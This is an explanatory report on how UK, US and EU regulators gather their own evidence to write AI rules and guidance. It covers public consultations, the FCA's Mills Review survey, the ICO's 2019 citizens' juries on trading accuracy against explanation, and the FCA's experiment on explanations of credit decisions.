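# Regulators running their own empirical research to set AI rules

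## What does it mean for a regulator to do its own research?

A regulator is a public body with legal power to make, interpret or enforce rules for others. Many regulators, such as data protection authorities and financial supervisors, now have to decide how laws written before current AI apply to it. Regulators have long relied on what companies tell them and what universities publish. Some have begun to gather their own evidence about AI by running surveys and experiments, testing AI systems, and supervising trials inside firms.

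Credit decisions show why a regulator might do its own research. Suppose a lender's algorithm wrongly marks a customer as a bad risk, and the lender turns the customer down and sends an explanation. A good explanation would let the customer spot the mistake and challenge it, but a regulator that has to define a good explanation will find little research on which kinds help people. Staff at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms treat their customers, faced this lack of research and ran an experiment with 8,860 adults. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues reported it in *Credit where credit is due* (2025).

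### Why the firm usually knows more

A regulated firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, a problem called information asymmetry. In *Seeking Truth for Power*, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) trace this gap to the firm's ordinary business. A manufacturer tests its own products, hears complaints from customers and workers, and owns the production process, so it can learn of a hazard decades before any government does, as tobacco companies did. The gap is usually wider for possible remedies, because the firm can judge far better than any official what a new design would cost or how long its factories would need to adopt it.

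Firms also have reason to keep quiet. Once one company tells the regulator that a cheap fix exists, the regulator can use that information to justify stricter requirements for the whole industry. Firms therefore gain if they all stay silent, although a company that could meet the stricter requirements more cheaply than its rivals may do better by speaking up. Legal powers to demand information are only of limited help. US agencies can compel disclosure only where Congress has authorised it, they have to know what to ask for, and firms rarely offer more than they are asked for.

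With AI, the regulator may not even know that a product exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with systems that a developer uses only inside its own business. To establish that a law covers such a system, the regulator needs facts such as its capabilities and the computing power used to train it, but it has no authority to demand those facts until it has established that the law applies. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI developers, does not require them to register, so the state has to work out whom the law covers. Officials who do get the facts may struggle to interpret them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to a severe shortage of AI expertise among US federal staff and to pay too low to attract specialists.

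A regulator usually gets its evidence from firms, from outsiders such as academics, consultants and advocacy groups, or from its own research. Firms know most, and they share it readily when it helps their case. Outsiders have less at stake, but their knowledge tends to be general. Coglianese and colleagues are sceptical of regulators doing their own research, and think a government should try to reproduce what firms already know only as a last resort. Their example is David Kessler, who as head of the US Food and Drug Administration had one of its laboratories investigate whether manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes. Staff tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, almost around the clock, and found nothing useful. Further studies also failed, including weeks spent looking for mica particles that might have carried the nicotine. Kessler soon learned much more from inside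 the industry.

But the tobacco companies already had the answer. A lender knows how its algorithm works but may know no more than anyone else about how customers interpret an explanation, and a regulator can study that with members of the public without the lender's help. A regulator's own research looks most worthwhile on questions like this, though even here firms may know something, because FCA rules require them, where appropriate, to test what they send to consumers.

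### Rules, codes and guidance

How a regulator uses its evidence depends on the kind of text it is writing. The FCA's *Reader's Guide* (2019), an introduction to its rulebook, draws the main distinction, between rules and guidance. Rules generally bind firms, and a firm that breaks one may face enforcement action and claims for damages. Guidance is a regulator's published account of how it interprets existing law. Firms may comply in other ways, but the FCA treats a firm that follows guidance as having complied with the rule behind it, so most compliance departments will follow it. Similarly, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not binding, but the Commission has said that they will guide its enforcement.

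UK data protection law has an intermediate tier, the statutory code of practice. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, failing to follow a code does not by itself make anyone liable, but courts and the regulator must take its relevant provisions into account. The process for making a code is also longer. The regulator must consult, assess whom the code will affect and how, publish a draft, and submit it to a panel of experts and affected people unless ministers have exempted the code from panel review. If the regulator rejects a panel recommendation, it must explain why. Either House of Parliament then has 40 days to block the final version.

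The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is now preparing such a code on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's client briefing *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The code draws on several sources, including the ICO's guidance on decisions made without meaningful human involvement, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. It also draws on a call for evidence on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) lists agent security, record-keeping and who is legally responsible for the data among the call's themes.

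Most AI cases so far concern guidance, largely because general laws already cover AI and it is unclear how they apply. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a study of AI in online advertising, concluded that language models and agents create no new set of data protection requirements, though they can change how organisations need to apply the existing ones. Similarly, the FCA has no rules that deal directly with explaining AI, but its Consumer Duty, a set of general rules on the treatment of retail customers, requires firms to give them the information they need to make informed decisions.

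The science is also unsettled. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how regulators can learn from applying the EU's AI Act, points out that experts have not agreed what test result counts as compliance for properties such as bias, accuracy or explainability, so a regulator would be rash to fix a number in a binding rule.

Regulators often issue guidance rather than rules, which makes it harder to tell whether research changed anything. When a regulator amends a rule, anyone can compare the old text with the new. Guidance often appears where there was no text before, so an outsider may see that a study came before the guidance without knowing whether it made any difference. Some researchers disclaim the link in advance. Belton and colleagues, for example, state that their findings set no expectations or guidance for firms. What the researchers measured, what the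 regulator wrote afterwards, and whether the research led to that guidance each need separate evidence.

### Seven methods, from least control to most

Regulators have seven main research methods, which differ in how much the regulator controls. It may control the question, the participants, the conditions they meet and, at the highest level of control, the law itself. Methods with more control do not necessarily support firmer conclusions. For example, a sandbox gives the regulator more control than a randomised experiment, which is in the middle of the range, but supports weaker claims about cause and effect.

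A consultation is an open call for written views or evidence on a draft rule or a question. The regulator sets the questions, and respondents decide what to send. US agencies generally have to hold one before issuing a binding rule. Under a procedure called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and must consider them before it issues the final rule (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). A consultation can turn up facts and objections that officials had not thought to ask about, but it cannot show how common a view is, because people choose whether to respond.

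In a survey, the regulator or its contractor also controls who answers. The FCA published a survey from April 2026 for its Mills Review, which looks at AI in retail finance. The survey used quotas for age, region, internet ability and other traits so that the sample would resemble UK users of retail financial services. Such a survey can show how many people report an attitude or habit, but they may act differently when they face a real decision. Belton and colleagues caution against relying on self-reported attitudes alone.

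A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears witnesses for several days and then votes on a policy question. A jury can show what ordinary people conclude once they have had time to learn and argue, but it is too small to measure national opinion. The organisers pick the witnesses and frame the question, and the jury might have voted differently with other witnesses.

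A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to different versions of something, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the version. *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, calls this strength internal validity. ACUS gives the example of an agency that wonders whether employers should enrol staff in a retirement plan automatically. The agency could ask some large employers to enrol randomly chosen employees by default, leave the others to sign up themselves, and compare the two groups' savings. Experiments are weaker on external validity, which is whether the result holds in other settings. People who judge invented loan applications on a screen may act differently when their own money is at stake, and firms that know they are in an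 experiment may change their behaviour to skew the result.

In a technical test, the regulator's staff, or a laboratory working for them, run the AI system and measure its outputs. The test gives direct evidence of how the system behaves on the chosen inputs, without relying on the firm's description. It gives less evidence about other uses. Buscemi and colleagues note in *MARLA* that a robustness result for a financial chatbot may reveal little about a diagnostic tool in healthcare. Where there is no agreed threshold, a score cannot settle whether the system is lawful.

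In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms develop or test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, sometimes with rules relaxed. A published exit report describes what was learned from each project. The FCA opened the first sandbox in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions had followed by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). Under the AI Act, every EU member state must have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. Some sandboxes offer only legal advice and supervision. Others add structured technical tests, which require the regulator to employ or contract experts. A sandbox can show how a requirement works on a real product, but it is a poor guide to the whole market because firms volunteer and the regulator then chooses among them.

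A temporary legal waiver goes furthest, because it suspends or alters the law for whoever holds it. ACUS suggests that an agency could waive a requirement if the firm meets the requirement's purpose another way, and later compare firms that took different approaches. The agency would then see how the alternative works in a live market. But firms that ask for waivers may differ from those that don't, which would make it hard to isolate the alternative's effect, so ACUS expects agencies to need statistical controls. The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions* (2018) also warns that insiders may get waivers more easily than new entrants, and that agencies may keep granting waivers when they should amend an outdated rule.

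### Who stands behind a study

A regulator's own research can be in-house, meaning that its staff design and analyse it, or commissioned, meaning that the regulator pays an outside body to do it, usually on a question the regulator sets. The credit experiment was mostly in-house, since four of its six authors worked at the FCA and the other two at the University of Warwick. The FCA published the Mills Review survey as external research. In-house work gives a regulator staff who understand the method and can scrutinise a firm's evidence, provided it can hire them. Commissioning gives a regulator access to skills it lacks, but when the contract ends, it loses much of what the contractor learned.

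Neither label shows how independent a study is. It helps to ask who chose the question, who held the data, who paid for the work or supplied the tools, and who decided what to publish. For the credit experiment, the question came from the FCA's own research programme on AI. The researchers built their example lending algorithm from credit-file data the FCA held, so they did not have to ask a lender for any. They recruited participants through Prolific, a commercial panel, and ran the study on Qualtrics, a commercial survey platform. The FCA published the result in its own series, where checks include independent referees, and left responsibility for errors with the authors. The answers would be quite different for a test in which a company lent its own model, could withdraw it at any point, and had a say over the final text.

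These answers matter for rule quality and regulatory capture. Rule quality is how well a rule fits the facts and achieves its aim at reasonable cost, and how easily it can be followed and corrected. Regulatory capture happens when an industry steadily shifts the rules that govern it away from the public interest and towards its own interests.

AI safety institutes are an awkward case because most of them are not regulators. They are state bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, that test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. They can still contribute to rule-making by supplying technical skill that many regulators lack, and a regulator or legislature may act on their findings. The EU has brought research and regulation closer together. Providers of the most advanced models must notify the AI Office, part of the European Commission,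 and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, with fines. Even so, the Commission looked beyond its own enforcement staff when it wrote its guidelines for those providers, drawing on a public consultation with hundreds of participants and on a pool of experts that its Joint Research Centre had set up to advise the AI Office.

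## What can a public consultation tell a regulator about AI?

Consultation is usually the cheapest research a regulator can do, because it needs no sample, laboratory or firm willing to take part. Staff write a draft rule, or a first view of how existing law applies, and ask for facts or arguments on particular points. In August 2024, for example, the ICO published a draft view of who is legally responsible for personal data in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). People had until 18 September to reply by email or through an online form, and the ICO expected the form to take 15 to 20 minutes (ICO, 2024).

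After the deadline, staff read the replies, sort them by theme, perhaps meet some respondents, and publish a summary alongside the regulator's decision. For decades, as Levin (2025) explains, US judges looked at how an agency had answered comments when deciding whether its rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court went further and described considering and responding to comments as a procedural duty in itself. An agency that ignores a serious objection therefore risks having a court overturn its rule.

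Under either system the regulator receives only what people choose to send. Writing a useful reply takes time and often a lawyer, so the people who reply are mostly those with a lot at stake or staff to spare. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research on US commenters which found that individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent enormous ones that seemed designed to fill the official record for a later lawsuit. A consultation is therefore useful for the facts, objections and references in the replies, not for a count of replies for and against.

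### What commenters send

Tran and colleagues studied the sources that commenters cite. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model" and got 208 results. From these they kept 40 dockets, which are agencies' public files on proposed rules or requests for information. The dockets came from ten agencies, and each had to be strongly related to AI and to have led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

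The dockets attracted 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed the 10,452 that were under two pages long, about three-quarters of the total, because earlier research suggests that such short comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the removed comments, and most of the others were form letters. The researchers also dropped images, spreadsheets, appended reports and near-identical letters from organised campaigns. In one pair, an animation artist and a small-business owner objected in almost the same words to AI companies training on their work. The remaining 2,664 comments are mostly long documents from organisations. Businesses are the largest group, with 709 comments.

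To find the citations, the researchers converted each comment to plain text and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract every sentence that cited something, together with its link, footnote or reference. They tested the model on 101 comments they had marked up by hand. It found about 90% of the hand-marked citing sentences, and about 82% of the sentences it extracted were correct. For links, footnotes and references, both figures were close to 80%.

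Simple rules, such as whether a web address ended in ".gov", then sorted most citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. A second model, Claude Opus 5, searched the web for the 2,714 citations that the rules could not place. The researchers accepted its answer in the 1,355 cases where it reported high confidence. They checked 623 of those by hand and found 620 correct. The final set had 26,540 citations, more than half of them to websites. Extraction errors could still distort a comparison between groups if the model made more of them with one group's style of referencing than with another's.

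Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers used a statistical model to compare groups at equal length. The model also allowed for organisations that comment repeatedly and for differences between dockets. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how the other groups compared.

| Type of commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of the same length |
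|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times |
| Government body | 2.15 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times |
| Individual | 0.62 times |

The differences among the top four groups are too small for the study to rank them, but all four clearly cited more than businesses did. Universities stood out most on research articles, which they cited at around eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, even though they usually speak for industry. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally and leave legal argument to their associations.

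Much of the cited research was very new. Preprints, papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of citations to research articles, and no type of commenter clearly relied on them more than businesses did. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. A consultation can therefore give a regulator findings well before journals publish them, but the regulator's staff then have to judge whether the work is sound.

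Some commenters mostly cited themselves. The researchers analysed self-citations by 779 commenters. Just over half cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 made 54.8% of all the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. An official who sees a long list of references in a comment should therefore check who wrote the cited work.

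Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for fears of information capture, in which an interest group gains influence by controlling or flooding the information a regulator relies on. Citation counts can support only part of that conclusion. They show what commenters supplied, but the researchers could not test what persuaded officials, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Comparing comments of equal length also leaves out any advantage a firm gains by writing more. A company may also cite nothing yet give the regulator a fact that no university could supply, such as how often its own model fails according to internal records.

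The researchers also call civil society groups "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the range of options for a decision-maker, because these groups cite every kind of source heavily. But a comment can cite 40 sources that all support the same policy. The study did not record which policy each comment favoured or how the comment used its sources, so its data cannot distinguish a broad review of the evidence from well-referenced advocacy.

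### How often comments change a rule

Studies of US rulemaking in general give a better idea of what agencies do with comments. Tran and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Alexander Love, who examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Love found that about two-thirds of the references to comments in final rules came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often referred to comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

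*When Will They Listen?*, an earlier Mercatus Center study of rules with a large economic impact, found that agencies changed something on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests for substantive changes succeeded significantly less often.

Rules still change a great deal between draft and final version. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, compared hundreds of proposed rules from 2016 to 2026 with their final texts and found that only about a third of the proposed obligations survived unchanged. Most of the others disappeared. This is compatible with Love's result, since one strong objection can remove a whole block of obligations while hundreds of other comments have no effect. A change of government or a court ruling can also remove obligations, so comparing drafts with final texts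 cannot show that comments caused the changes. The best evidence of cause is usually the regulator's own explanation of what it changed and why.

### The ICO's generative AI consultation

Between January and August 2024, the ICO published five calls for evidence on how data protection law applies to generative AI, each with a draft position. The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) reports 192 responses from organisations and 22 from members of the public. These totals count an organisation five times if it answered all five calls. Replies fell from 93 for the first call, on web scraping, to 17 for the last. ICO staff also held three roundtables, with civil society, the creative industries and technology firms, and a workshop with the CNIL, the French data protection authority.

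After reading the replies, the ICO updated two of its five positions. It kept its positions on purpose limitation (the principle that organisations should not reuse personal data for incompatible purposes), on accuracy, and on who in the supply chain is legally responsible for the data.

One update concerned web scraping, the automated collection of material from websites. UK law requires an organisation to have a legal ground for using personal data. In its draft, the ICO concluded that the only realistic ground for training on scraped data was "legitimate interests". To rely on it, a developer must have a legitimate purpose, the use of the data must be necessary for that purpose, and people's own interests must not override it. The ICO initially thought that most generative AI training probably needed scraped data.

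Creative businesses disputed this. They sent evidence that publishers collect personal data directly from people and license it openly, so scraping was not the only method. The ICO then wrote that whether scraping was necessary was not settled, and that developers who scrape should show why they cannot use another source. It kept its view that legitimate interests was the only available legal ground.

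The other update concerned people's rights over their data, such as the right to have it erased. The draft had mentioned article 11 of the UK's data protection regulation, which covers organisations that cannot identify the people in their data. In their replies, technology trade bodies cited the article to argue that data in a model is not personal if the developer cannot tell whom it relates to. In its final position, the ICO warned organisations against using article 11 to avoid their obligations. A developer that relies on it must show that it cannot identify the person, and must let the person supply more information. The ICO added that developers must build safeguards into their systems from the start.

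There is unusually direct evidence that the consultation changed the ICO's text on web scraping. The ICO wrote that responses had suggested other ways of collecting data and that it "therefore" expected developers to justify their choice. The link is less explicit for article 11, although the new warning addresses an argument made in the replies. Both changes were modest, and the ICO described the two positions as largely unchanged. The changes were to published positions, and the ICO said it would update its main AI guidance later, after Parliament had finished reforming data protection law.

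The ICO learned from the consultation how firms understood the law. Many developers claimed that they processed personal data only incidentally, implying that the rules did not apply to them. Others argued that court decisions on search engines should also cover AI training. The ICO's response corrects seven such misconceptions. A regulator that had only read the research literature might not have known that these corrections were needed.

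Respondents to the ICO's consultation suggested many technical safeguards, but the ICO reported that, apart from theoretical or proof-of-concept proposals, it did not receive enough verifiable evidence to assess whether they work. Developers told the ICO that filters on a model's outputs could protect people's rights, and civil society groups replied that users could easily get round them. Nobody supplied test results that would settle the disagreement. The companies that run these systems are the most likely to have such results but, like any regulated firm, they have reasons to withhold them.

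The law requires developers to show that they pass the legitimate interests test, so the ICO concluded that those who offered little evidence about safeguards might struggle to pass it. Almond (2024), the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, wrote in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their information* that the consultation had found a serious lack of transparency about training data across the industry.

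The ICO received even less evidence on costs and benefits. About 100 respondents answered at least one question on this, and only 16 of them developed generative AI. In the call on purpose limitation, no respondent could quantify the cost. The ICO warned that the sample was too small and unrepresentative to support conclusions about the market. The same caution applies to the share of survey-form respondents who agreed with its drafts, which ranged from 44% to 75%. In the call on individual rights, 50% agreement meant three respondents out of six.

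Some developers disagreed with the ICO about a technical fact, arguing that their models do not store personal data. The ICO's view was that a model may hold training data in a form that someone could retrieve, and it said that the question needed more research. A regulator would have to examine the models to answer it, since more consultation responses would not. The CNIL has since issued guidance on the same problem.

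### The Mills Review and its consumer survey

The FCA combined a consultation with other research in 2026. Its Board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. The call for input ran from 26 January to 24 February. Ropes & Gray's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* (2026) lists the four themes of its questions as the evolution of AI technology, the effects on firms and markets, consumer trends, and the future approach to regulation.

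The review's 140 written submissions gave Mills a detailed picture of what firms were doing and worrying about. Many firms said they expected to stay responsible for outcomes but could see little of how the AI models they bought worked. Respondents disagreed about whether AI would help new competitors or entrench large firms. Consumer advisers described people who had already made poor financial decisions based on inaccurate AI answers.

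*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) also reports that no firm asked for a change to the accountability model of the Senior Managers Regime, which makes executives personally accountable for their areas. This is fairly informative, because executives have an obvious interest in weakening that accountability. Some other figures from the submissions are much less informative. For example, the review reports that around 41% of technology providers and more digitally advanced firms expected AI to improve quickly, but this is a share of those who chose to write in, not of the industry.

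The submissions were weakest on what ordinary customers think. Few customers answer a regulator's call for input, so consumer organisations have to speak for them. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* argued that AI would widen the digital divide, citing 1.6 million adults without a phone, tablet or laptop. It also asked for mandatory labels on AI products linked to financial decisions. Which? (2026), another consumer group, told the FCA that it was still exploring more ways to learn consumers' views on new AI services.

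The FCA's own researchers therefore ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds between 10 and 18 March, with consumers of different ages and levels of financial confidence. Participants reacted to examples of future services, and most wanted AI to help them decide but not act on its own. Many assumed that safeguards already existed, although they knew little about what regulation covers. Eight groups can show that people make this assumption, but not how common it is.

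Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts between 21 and 29 April. The FCA wanted to know, among other things, whether people understood what they could do if a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT gave them bad investment advice. Respondents could answer that the firm had to consider a complaint fairly, that they could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, or that neither applied.

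Only 40% of respondents knew that neither protection applied, while 39% did not know and 21% chose at least one wrong answer. Among people who already used AI for their finances, the share with a wrong answer rose to 41%, so the people most exposed to bad advice were also the most likely to believe in a protection that did not exist. A consultation is unlikely to have revealed this, because people who are mistaken about their rights do not know they have anything to report.

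The survey also found that people were less willing to use AI the more control it had. Some 36% said they would use an AI that only assists, 30% one that acts with permission, and 20% one that acts on its own within goals they have set. About 16% of people who manage their own money in some way already used AI to help, mostly to summarise or explain information. A firm's submission might describe strong demand among its own customers, but it could not show how that compares with demand in the rest of the population. The firm would also be unlikely to mention the 24% who said nothing would persuade them to use AI in financial services.

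These answers are still about imagined products. Mills's summary that one in five UK adults are "already open to AI making decisions for them" is based on the 20% who said they were likely to use a service the survey described. The finding on complaints is more reliable because the survey tested what people knew, using a question with a correct answer.

Mills published the review on 6 July 2026 with seven recommendations. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) gives the list, and a law firm's briefing, A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), explains what each would involve:

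1. Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, meaning the boundary of what the FCA regulates. The FCA would review it within three to six months, including the effect of general-purpose chatbots that are outside it.
2. Strengthen coordination and oversight across the whole system, since many firms may come to depend on the same few AI suppliers.
3. Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory framework, starting with clearer explanations of how existing duties apply.
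4. Scale up the FCA's AI Lab, so that the regulator can evaluate AI systems itself without relying only on firms' or providers' assessments.
5. Lay the foundations for "agentic finance", in which AI agents carry out transactions for people. This would include deciding how to authorise and identify agents and how to hold them accountable.
6. Build an AI-enabled model of supervision, in which the FCA uses AI agents in its own work.
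7. Develop a free, AI-enabled service that gives the public reliable financial information and guidance.

The submissions seem to have shaped the third recommendation most clearly. Mills writes that respondents wanted clarity about how to apply the existing rules and did not seek to change the system. Firms that have already paid to comply with those rules might be expected to say so, although consumer groups also took part. The survey bears most directly on the first recommendation, because it estimates how many people wrongly assume that the FCA's protections extend to chatbots, and so how many the gap could affect. But submissions had already raised the problem of AI tools outside the FCA's perimeter, so Mills might have recommended a review without the survey.

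The review did not itself change any rules. Mills left those decisions to the FCA's Board and executives. According to A&O Shearman, the FCA planned to publish examples of good and poor practice in AI later in 2026. That publication would not by itself show that the review had an effect, because the FCA had also been asking firms directly what was working well and where they needed clarity.

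## What did UK regulators learn by testing how AI decisions are explained?

Consultations mostly draw responses from organisations, so a regulator that wants to know how ordinary people see a problem has to ask them. The ICO and the FCA have both done this on how organisations should explain AI decisions. In 2019 the ICO helped to commission two citizens' juries on how much accuracy people would give up to get an explanation. The FCA's experiment on credit decisions, published in February 2025, tested which explanations help people spot a wrong decision.

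### Two juries and three imaginary systems

In April 2018 the UK government asked the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. It was unclear how much explanation the law required. The EU's data protection regulation, which then applied in the UK, gave people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with serious effects. It mentioned an explanation of the decision itself only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage that helps lawyers interpret the law.

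The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute called their work Project ExplAIn. According to their *Project explAIn Interim report*, they considered surveys and focus groups but thought the subject too complex for either. The ICO therefore commissioned citizens' juries jointly with a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester, which was studying public views of AI in healthcare. A social enterprise, Citizens' Juries c.i.c., ran them with the Jefferson Center, the US organisation that developed the method in the 1970s.

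The two juries, each with 18 members, met for five days in February 2019, one in Manchester and the other in Coventry. The organisers chose the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match jurors' existing attitudes to automated decisions with those in a national survey. Each juror received £500. A panel of three people with no stake in the outcome checked the materials for bias. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) is the peer-reviewed account of the juries.

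On the first two days, jurors heard four expert witnesses. One described the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, one covered the law, one argued for putting accuracy first, and one argued for putting explanations first. Over the next two days, the jurors considered four situations in which an organisation had to choose between three imaginary AI systems:

- System A was right 75% of the time and gave a full explanation, so that people could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
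- System B was right 85% of the time, about as often as human experts, and gave a partial explanation. People could find out which factors counted but not how they counted.
- System C was right 95% of the time and gave almost no explanation.

After discussing each situation in small groups, jurors voted anonymously. The table combines the votes of both juries.

| Situation | System A (75%, full explanation) | System B (85%, partial) | System C (95%, none) |
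|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical situations, jurors wanted a quick, correct answer and thought the reasons could come later. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, they cared less about accuracy because they doubted that any job had a single best candidate, and they thought rejected applicants could use feedback to improve. In criminal justice, many wanted offenders to know what to work on and people to be able to challenge decisions based on biased data.

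The criminal justice vote was close. The fully explained system came first with 15 votes, but 21 of the 36 jurors preferred a system that gave up some or all of the explanation for more accuracy.

The two juries voted very differently on recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose System B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly, with six for each system. Both juries had the same facilitators, materials and presentations. If the ICO had run only one jury, it would have found either strong support for a compromise or no preference, depending on the city. The juries voted similarly in the other three situations, which makes those results more trustworthy.

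### What the votes could not show

The organisers invented the accuracy levels to give jurors clear choices. In 1,000 decisions, System A would make 250 mistakes and System C would make 50, so jurors who chose A were accepting 200 extra mistakes in return for explanations. Real systems may differ by much less. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, in which case people would not have to give up accuracy to get explanations. Because each situation used the same three accuracy levels, the votes cannot show how small the gap would have to be for jurors who chose the unexplained system for strokes to change their minds.

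Jurors also heard from different kinds of witness for the medical and non-medical situations. For the medical ones, they heard from people close to patients' experience, including a patient waiting for a kidney. For recruitment and criminal justice, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. This may explain some of the difference between the votes. A rejected applicant, for instance, might have made a stronger case for explanations than a recruiter did.

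In their interim report, the ICO and the Turing Institute acknowledged two more problems with the juries. They had told jurors little about robustness (whether a system stays accurate when conditions change), so the unexplained system may have looked more reliable than it would be. The questions may also have led jurors to think about the majority who would get a correct decision. Some industry representatives who later discussed the results doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

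### What reached the ICO's guidance

When asked general questions on the last day, none of the jurors thought that organisations should explain AI decisions in every context, and only one thought that an AI decision needed an explanation where a human would not normally give one. In March 2019 the ICO and the Turing Institute presented the findings at three roundtables, one for data scientists, one for senior executives, and one for compliance staff and lawyers. Participants generally found the jurors' demands modest and achievable. Executives suggested that firms that cited technical difficulty as their reason for not explaining their systems were more often avoiding the cost. Private-sector representatives outnumbered those from the public and charity sectors by 43 to 14.

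The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute then revised their outline for the guidance. They made context one of its three principles, alongside transparency and accountability, and planned a list of explanation types for organisations to choose from. After a further consultation, they published the final guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, in May 2020.

Two parts of the final text resemble the jurors' answers. One says organisations should choose which explanations to prioritise based on the sector, the use and the effect on the person. The other says that where people would expect an explanation from a human, they should expect one from whoever is accountable for the AI system.

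The jurors' clearest votes had less effect on the guidance. In the medical situations, nearly all of them were content with a system that explained almost nothing, and van der Veer and colleagues argued against a right to an explanation in all circumstances. But the guidance has no exemption for healthcare, and one of its annexes is a worked example of explaining a cancer diagnosis. The ICO and the Turing Institute wrote that if an AI-assisted decision uses personal data, data protection law "still expects you to explain it" to the people affected. Guidance can only interpret the law, so the jurors could influence the kind of explanation the ICO recommended but could not remove the duty to give one.

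The juries probably made the ICO's emphasis on context stronger and easier to defend, but the published record does not show that they changed the ICO's mind. Van der Veer and colleagues write that their findings informed the guidance, and the interim report attributes the revised outline to the juries and roundtables together, but both accounts come from people involved in the project. Carl Wiper, for example, was an ICO manager who chaired one of the roundtables and is also an author of the jury study. The law already pointed towards context, since what counts as "meaningful" information depends on the decision, so the ICO might have reached the same principle without a jury.

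*Explaining decisions made with AI*, the guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, has never been a statutory code, and its future is uncertain. Its landing page carried a notice that it was under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. The guidance describes a general ban, with narrow exceptions, on fully automated decisions with serious effects. In February 2026 the Act replaced that ban with a more permissive system based on safeguards (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

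The ICO is rewriting its advice in stages. In March 2026 it began consulting on draft guidance that covers only the provisions specific to automated decisions (ICO, 2026). According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft advises organisations against "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works", which might confuse people.

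Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to prepare the statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), the law firm Burges Salmon expected the code that year. But Rijo reported that the ICO was taking evidence on AI agents for the code until 20 November.

### The FCA's experiment

The juries did not consider what an explanation should contain, how it should look or when people should receive it. The ICO and the Turing Institute admitted that the findings therefore did not translate directly into advice on those points. The FCA's experiment dealt with what an explanation should contain.

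Each of the 8,860 participants imagined applying for a credit card and judged five applications. For each one they saw the applicant's profile, the lender's decision and a message from the lender explaining how an algorithm had helped to make it. They knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and they had to accept the decision or challenge it. They earned money for correct answers. Belton and colleagues assigned each participant at random to one of four explanations:

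- **Data list.** This showed every piece of information available to the algorithm, where it came from and the average for past applicants. It did not show which items the algorithm had used. This was the baseline.
- **Factors.** This showed only the information that the algorithm had used, how important each item was, and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
- **Combined.** This added the sources and averages to the factors explanation.
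- **Combined plus rule.** This also gave the exact rule that had produced the decision.

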